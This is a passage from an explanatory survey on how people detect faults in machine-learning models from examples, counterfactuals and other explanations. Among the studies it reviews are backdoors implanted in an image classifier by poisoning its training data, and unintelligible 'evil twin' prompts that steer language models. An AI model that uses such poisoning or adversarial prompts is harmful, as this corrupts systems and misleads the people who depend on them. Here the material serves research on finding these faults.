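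The cow detector illustrates the main idea. With weights wₐ for the animal and w_g for the grass, a cow at (1, 0.2) and an empty pasture at (0, 0.867) get the same score only if wₐ is about two-thirds of w_g. The detector's weights of 2 and 3 happen to satisfy this. But the weights that do form a line in the plane of possible weights, and a line has no area, so weights drawn at random from a continuous range would miss it with probability 1.

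The proof for language models has four steps:

1. For two different prompts, consider the squared distance between their internal states as a function of the model's parameters. This function is analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness.
2. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. The researchers rule out the first case by constructing parameters that give the two prompts different states.
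3. Random initial parameters therefore avoid a collision with probability 1. Gradient descent preserves this, because its steps cannot squeeze a region with volume into a set without any.
4. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the same holds for all pairs together.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in existing models and found none among about 5 billion pairs of prompts. In a harder test, they took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every possible next token to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and they again found no collisions. They also recovered prompts exactly from the internal states at every position in the text.

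But the theorem only rules out exact equality, and two different states can still lead to the same answer. If we change the cow detector's first weight from 2 to 2.001, the cow and the empty pasture score 0.101 and 0.1 instead of tying, but both still get the label "cow", so the fault remains. Similarly, a language model can preserve every word of a question in its internal state even when the answer doesn't depend on most of them, as the input reduction experiments suggest.

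Different prompts can also produce very similar states, and Nikolaou and colleagues found five such pairs. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found no collisions at full precision or after rounding the states to 8 bits, but found some at 4 bits. For the prompts that were hardest to tell apart, the distance between their states per changed token shrank as the prompts got longer.

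The noise-like image metamers have counterparts in text. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed and McCabe (2023) searched for prompts that make a model behave as it does with an ordinary prompt. The prompts they found are unintelligible to people, yet they often work on other models too. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) likewise warns that an input built to match a model's output need not resemble the original input. It calls language models invertible only in a restricted sense that excludes arbitrary generated inputs.

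Like the noise-like images, unintelligible prompts have no clear correct answer, so readable pairs are more useful for finding a wrong concept.

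## Experiments on whether people notice the difference

An example can reveal a model's fault only if the person who sees it draws the right conclusion. To find out how often people do, researchers have built models with known faults, shown participants different kinds of explanation, and checked whether the participants' conclusions were correct.

### Two invented animals

Sixt and colleagues invented two animals, Peeky and Stretchy, so that participants would have no expectations about them. Each animal is made of eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs slides along the body, pointing inwards on a Peeky and outwards on a Stretchy. On a scale from 0 to 1, Peekies have a leg position of at most 0.52 and Stretchies of at least 0.48. Between those values, the legs don't determine the label.

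The researchers then planted two biases, one in colour and one in block shape. In the ambiguous range, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour gave the classifier extra information. Further from the middle, the colours gradually evened out. Clear Peekies had mostly cubic blocks and clear Stretchies mostly rounded ones, but shape didn't help classify the ambiguous animals. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the label.

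A network trained on biased data may not use the bias, so Sixt and colleagues changed one feature at a time and reran the classifier. Changing the legs flipped its label 41.7 percent of the time, colour 7.1 percent, shape 3.9 percent and background 2.6 percent. Shape and background flipped the label at similar rates, but shape had a more predictable effect on the score. The change in shape explained 31 percent of the variation in how the score changed, and the change in colour explained 75 percent. The change in background explained less than 1 percent, because it raised the score about as often as it lowered it.

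Each of the 240 participants in the main experiment saw one of three displays, all with the same number of images. The baseline was a grid of 50 random pictures in five columns, sorted by the model's score from "very certain Peeky" to "very certain Stretchy". In each row of the counterfactual display, a single animal gradually changed from one kind into the other. The concept display highlighted parts of pictures that matched patterns in the network's internal features. Participants then judged whether each of five features was relevant to the system. The table shows the share of correct answers among the 192 people whose responses passed the quality checks.

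| Feature | Relevant? | Sorted images | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | Yes | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour of the animal | Yes | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Shape of the blocks | Yes | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Colour of the background | No | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | No | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Sixt and colleagues expected counterfactuals to work better than the sorted images, but the overall difference was not significant (p = 0.44). Counterfactuals helped with some features and hurt with another, so the result doesn't prove that the two displays are equally good.

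Counterfactuals helped participants notice the colour bias. The sorted grid included exceptions to the colour pattern, blue Stretchies and red Peekies, and many participants assumed that a relevant feature had to fit every picture. Most people who reasoned this way missed the bias, while those who looked for a tendency did better. A counterfactual row shows the same animal throughout, so a viewer can see its colour change with the score.

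Counterfactuals made people worse at judging whether the background was relevant, because the images changed it slightly. Sixt and colleagues trained another network to measure each feature in the generated images. On scales from 0 to 1, the legs changed by 0.662 along a row, the blocks' shape by 0.624, the animal's colour by 0.440 and the background by only 0.045. In their written answers, 29 participants said that the background had stayed the same. Another 21 noticed the change, and 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant. Of the 62 people in this group, 13 got the question wrong, so this small change explains nearly all of their mistakes.

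The shift occurs because running the network backwards doesn't limit the change to features that affect the score consistently. Sixt and colleagues recommend developing counterfactuals that alter only relevant features, but a program would first have to work out which features those are. A simpler remedy would be to change only the background of a few animals and show people how little the score changes.

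Both results call for some caution. The researchers had not planned the comparisons for individual features, and after correction for multiple tests, the p-values for colour and background were each 0.033.

Participants who used the concept display were right less than half the time on every feature. Calling all five features relevant would have scored 60 percent. Four out of five participants wrongly called the background relevant, and more than half wrongly called the legs irrelevant. The display highlighted regions, and an animal's colour and shape occupy the same region, so people could not tell which mattered.

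The sorted images' good performance also supports explanation by example, since this baseline consists of real examples with the model's scores. But it depended on a varied collection, in which most of the invented animals had colours and backgrounds unrelated to their legs. In the cow detector's training photographs, cows and grass always appear together, so a sorted grid would have cows in pastures at one end and pictures without cows or grass at the other. A counterfactual search could still separate the two features if its generator could draw a cow without grass.

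### Picking an implanted fault from a list

If the collection contains no picture that triggers the fault, somebody has to synthesise one. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether people can recognise a fault from such images. They implanted 12 faults, called trojans, in an ImageNet classifier by altering a small part of its training data. Each fault connects a trigger with an unrelated label, and there were three types:

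1. In four cases the trigger was a small patch. For example, a smiley emoji anywhere in a picture produced the label "bullfrog".
2. In four cases it was a visual style. Any picture redrawn with the texture of elephant skin became "ice cream".
3. In four cases it was an ordinary object already in the photograph. A picture with a fork in it became "cicada".

Nine methods then synthesised images for the wrong label. Four were versions of activation maximisation. Others searched for a patch that produces the label when pasted into many pictures, some by adjusting an image generator to make the patch look more natural. One of the researchers' new methods, SNAFUE, starts with such synthetic patches, looks for natural images that the classifier represents similarly, and keeps those that fool it best.

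For each fault, 900 participants saw the ten best images from one of nine methods, with 100 people per method, and another 100 saw the images from all nine. They chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. No single method let people find the right trigger more than half of the time. Showing all the images together worked best, but not by a statistically significant margin. The most successful methods were SNAFUE, the two that used a generator to make patches, and one version of activation maximisation applied to the output for the wrong label. Images for individual neurons inside the network helped less, perhaps because the network recognises a trigger through a combination of neurons.

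None of the methods succeeded with the style faults, even though the style triggers produced the wrong label in 82 to 100 percent of test images, compared with 31 to 43 percent for the object triggers. A likely reason is that several of the methods search for a patch, and a small patch is a poor way to show a texture that covers the whole image.

The test was also easier than real debugging. The researchers knew which label each fault produced and synthesised images for that label, whereas a developer would have to examine all 1,000 classes. Participants chose from options that included the right answer. Casper and colleagues add that implanted faults tend to create unusually strong associations, so faults learned from ordinary data may be harder to find.

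On the other hand, the arbitrary pairings kept people from using background knowledge, which often helps them. A person who knows how photographers work might suspect, before seeing any examples, that a cow detector relies on grass, but nobody would guess that forks are connected with cicadas.

### Looking for a cue that nobody has mentioned

Both experiments told people what to consider. Sixt and colleagues explicitly asked about the background, and Casper and colleagues listed the trigger among the options. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined what happens without this help in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

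Researchers trained classifiers on images with an added cue that always went with one class. The cue was a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then added the cue to images that the model had put in other classes. A model counted as faulty if this moved more than 85 percent of those images into the cue's class, and as sound if it moved less than 10 percent.

One of the explanations they tested shows people the training examples that most influenced the model's answer. A method called influence functions estimates how the loss on a test image xₜ would change if a training image xᵢ had slightly more weight in training:

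I(xₜ, xᵢ) = −∇ℓ(xₜ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(xᵢ).

Here ℓ is the loss, ∇ℓ is its gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The gradients are similar when training on the two images would change the parameters in similar directions. The program ranks all training images by this estimate and displays the highest-ranked ones.

Suppose we apply this to the cow detector, with the cow in the pasture as the test image. The most influential training images would probably be other cows in pastures, which look like good reasons for the label. If the test image is an empty pasture, the same training images come up, but they share only grass with it. People can therefore notice the fault from these examples only if they have already thought of testing an empty pasture.

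Adebayo and colleagues found this pattern in classifiers that estimate a child's stage of development from X-rays of the hand. When the test image contained the cue, more of the top-ranked training images contained it too. But the faulty model also scored better on a common measure of quality, the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the same class as the test image. A developer who relied on this measure might therefore trust the faulty model more than the sound one.

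In the human study, 200 people rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some participants learned about possible spurious cues in advance. The table shows the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
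|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

People who saw influential training images gave both models a 3, with or without a warning. The examples made them more cautious overall but did not help them tell the models apart. The only group that clearly rejected the faulty model had received a warning and saw concept scores, which measure how strongly a class depends on a concept the user supplies. The cue was one of these concepts, so these participants knew what to look for and had a score for it.

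Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when people don't know the cue. That is fair for the training images but slightly harsh on heat maps and concept scores. Even without a warning, people who saw either of these rated the faulty model one point lower than the sound one. The ratings also seem noisy, since among people who saw only predictions, those who had been warned preferred the faulty model.

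Willingness to recommend a model is an indirect measure of whether someone noticed its fault. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, participants called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Some people who gave the faulty dog classifier a 3 may have noticed the cue and decided it didn't matter much.

The task is much easier when people know what a right answer looks like. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) asked 713 people to correct misplaced boxes that should have enclosed a face, and their corrections were generally good.

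### Predicting a model without understanding it

Many studies ask participants to predict a model's answers instead of identifying its fault. This is a good test in principle, because a person who knows that a cow detector relies on grass can predict its mistake when a cow is on a beach. But people can sometimes predict an answer without knowing the reason for it.

Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, tested counterfactuals on a classifier that labels chest X-rays as showing pneumonia, which makes parts of the lungs look cloudy, or not. They trained a generator to translate X-rays from one class to the other and added an extra penalty for each translated image that the classifier did not give the new label. The classifier gave the new label to 94.7 percent of translated images with this penalty, compared with 37.8 percent without it.

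The 118 participants, nearly all without experience in health care, predicted the classifier's answer for 12 X-rays. The classifier was wrong on half of them. One group could use a slider to turn each X-ray into its counterfactual. The other two could blend in a heat map, made by LIME for one group and by another method, LRP, for the other. The counterfactual group predicted the classifier's answers much better than either heat-map group, by about one and a half standard deviations (d = 1.55 and 1.47).

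However, as in the study of alterfactuals for shoes, the explanation could give away the answer, because participants saw it for the same image whose label they had to predict. The generator clears the lungs if the classifier's answer was "pneumonia" and clouds them if it was "healthy". The heat maps gave no such clue, because they tended to highlight the same areas for both answers.

The participants also described what they thought the classifier relied on. People in the counterfactual group mentioned cloudiness or clarity more often (d = 0.66 against LIME and 0.85 against LRP), while people with heat maps often named organs or regions. These descriptions are better evidence of understanding because nobody could get them from a single image. But the classifier had no planted fault, and it was supposed to use cloudiness. The result therefore shows that counterfactuals can teach lay people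 a medical sign, but not that they can show people when a model has learned the wrong one.

In this study, the LIME group predicted the classifier's decisions far less accurately than the counterfactual group did, but the two groups' trust in the classifier did not differ significantly. Mertes and colleagues suggest that the LIME group's trust may have been unjustified.

In *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) tested a game that distinguishes knowing which features matter from using a model successfully. Players chose how many leaves of each of five plants to feed an alien, and a model predicted its health. Only three of the plants mattered. When a diet failed, two groups could ask for counterfactual suggestions, one group from DiCE and the other from UFCE, which takes the user's preferences into account. A third group received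 no suggestions.

Among the 70 players in the analysis, both counterfactual groups were better than the third group at saying which plants mattered, with no significant difference between the two (adjusted p = 1). But the UFCE group scored higher in the game than the DiCE group (adjusted p = 0.022). The players with DiCE also changed the two irrelevant plants more often, which wasted part of their budget. A player can follow a good suggestion without learning why it works, so a method can give better advice without explaining the model better.

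How well people think they understand a model can differ from both kinds of performance. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) gave 64 students of technical subjects a classifier with five input features, labelled only A to E. A, B and C determined the outcome in the data, while D and E were related to each other but had no effect on it. The students had 30 minutes to work this out by generating sets of ten counterfactuals.

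The program's settings stayed fixed for one group of students. For a second group, the program chose at random how freely each feature could change, and the third group chose this themselves with sliders. Afterwards, the students named the relevant features, predicted the labels of new inputs, and said which change would reverse a label.

| Average result | Fixed settings | Random settings | Settings chosen by the student |
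|---|---|---|---|
| Score for understanding (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Students' rating of their own understanding (out of 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Frustration (higher is worse) | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |

The scores for understanding and satisfaction did not differ significantly. But students with fixed settings rated their own understanding higher than those with sliders, and those with sliders were the most frustrated. Kölmel and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they understand a complicated system. With about 21 students in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit of the sliders. The task was also fairly easy, so scores had limited room to improve.

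Control over the search might matter more with a faulty image classifier. Someone who suspects that the classifier relies on the grass could hold the animal fixed and see whether the label still changes. The students worked with letters of the alphabet, which gave them no such suspicion to test. They mostly used the sliders to simplify the task, excluding a third of the features on average.

Naming the relevant features is the closest of these measures to diagnosing a fault. Predicting answers is also useful if the test images are new and come without explanations. Satisfaction and self-reported understanding are poor substitutes for either, as Hong and Roth also found when GPT-4's explanations raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy.

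### Choosing a fair comparison

The study of chest X-rays compared counterfactuals with heat maps, and the study with sliders compared three ways of displaying counterfactuals. Neither included a group that saw no explanation, so we can't tell how much participants learned from the counterfactuals and how much they would have worked out without them. In the X-ray study, participants saw the classifier's answer after every prediction they made, and they could have learned something from those answers alone.

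A comparison with heat maps can also make counterfactuals look better than they are, because a poor heat map may mislead people and be worse than no explanation. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,150 participants in which one group saw no explanations and another saw maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the image without using the classifier. The group that saw these maps was worse at predicting the classifier's decisions than the group that saw none.

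This experiment also separated learning from testing. Participants saw explanations for a few training images and then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new ones. The X-ray study could have avoided giving away the answers by doing the same.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a way to build the comparison into every question. A predictor sees an input x, the model's answer y and a related input x′, and predicts the model's answer to x′. It then predicts again with the explanation e:

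first prediction = P(x, y, x′), second prediction = P(x, y, e, x′).

Since everything else is the same, any improvement should come from the explanation, although human participants could also do better on a second attempt just because they had more time to think. A control group that answered twice without an explanation would show how much the extra time helps.

Even a group without explanations may be too weak a baseline. In the alien game, the control group got no suggestions, so its lower score doesn't show that the suggestions had to be counterfactuals. A list of successful diets might have helped players just as much. The sorted images used by Sixt and colleagues are a stronger baseline because they give people as many pictures as the counterfactual display and include the model's scores.

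Sixt and colleagues estimate that a study comparing one explanation method with their baseline of sorted images would cost about £1,400, so including this baseline is not especially expensive.

### Letting another model read the examples

Recruiting hundreds of people for each new method is slow, so researchers have tried using models instead. Casper and colleagues gave their multiple-choice questions to CLIP, an image-and-text model. Its results were worse and less consistent than people's, and they concluded that human trials were still the best standard.

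Later models that can discuss an image in ordinary language may still overlook the kind of difference that a counterfactual is meant to show. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports a test in which models saw an animal next to an altered version with one extra leg and had to say whether both had the same number of legs. The models did no better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, apparently because they relied on prior knowledge of the animals instead of counting.

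Those models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may do much better, but the type of mistake is still a reason for caution. A model that has learned that dogs have four legs may miss evidence to the contrary, just as a person who expects a classifier to agree with them may. If the reader and the classifier have learned from similar photographs, they may also share a fault. For example, a reader that also associates cows with grass might not flag a problem when the "cow" label disappears along with the grass.

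Participants in most of these studies could not make new examples to test their ideas, but an automated investigator can. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) introduces CHIVE, a program that runs a language model on many prompts and looks for unexpected behaviour in its responses. An agent then edits the prompts to find what causes each behaviour. The program produced thousands of explanations when applied to real conversations with users. Each includes a prediction of how the model will respond to further edits, so others can check it without trusting the agent's reading of the original examples.

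### From planted faults to natural ones

Planting a fault gives researchers a correct answer to check participants' answers against, but a planted fault can be easier or harder to find than a natural one. Synthetic data remove the expectations people bring to familiar objects. This makes comparisons between explanation methods easier to interpret, but it also removes belief projection, people's assumption that a model will label things as they would. People who do well with Peekies and Stretchies might do worse with cows because they think they already know how a cow detector works.

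The participants were also unusually well prepared. In the main experiment by Sixt and colleagues, everyone had a university degree, watched three training videos and had to pass comprehension tests. The researchers replaced 145 people who failed these tests or did not finish, and later excluded another 48. This screening makes sense for measuring what an explanation can achieve under good conditions, but a company that sent the same display to its customers should expect them to understand less from it.

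Sixt and colleagues argue that a method that does badly on their invented animals would probably also do badly on natural images whose features overlap. This seems right for concept displays, since colour is hard to separate from shape whether the animals are invented or real. Good results are less likely to carry over, because a network that models simple coloured blocks almost perfectly can produce clean counterfactuals, whereas a generator of farm photographs may change the animal, the grass and the light together.

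Experiments need sound models as well as faulty ones. Every question in the study by Casper and colleagues had a real trigger among its options, so the study could not measure how often people would see a fault in a model that had none. Adebayo and colleagues included sound classifiers. Without them, readers could easily have mistaken the general caution caused by the training images for successful detection.

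Tests of explanations for language models have a similar limitation. *Would this change your answer?* observes that they have mostly used narrow settings, such as hints that researchers plant in a prompt. Its alternative is to start with behaviour whose cause nobody knows and test whether an explanation predicts the effect of new edits. The same approach would work for images. If participants said that a classifier relied on grass, researchers could test this by editing the grass in new photographs, even if they had not already known about the fault.
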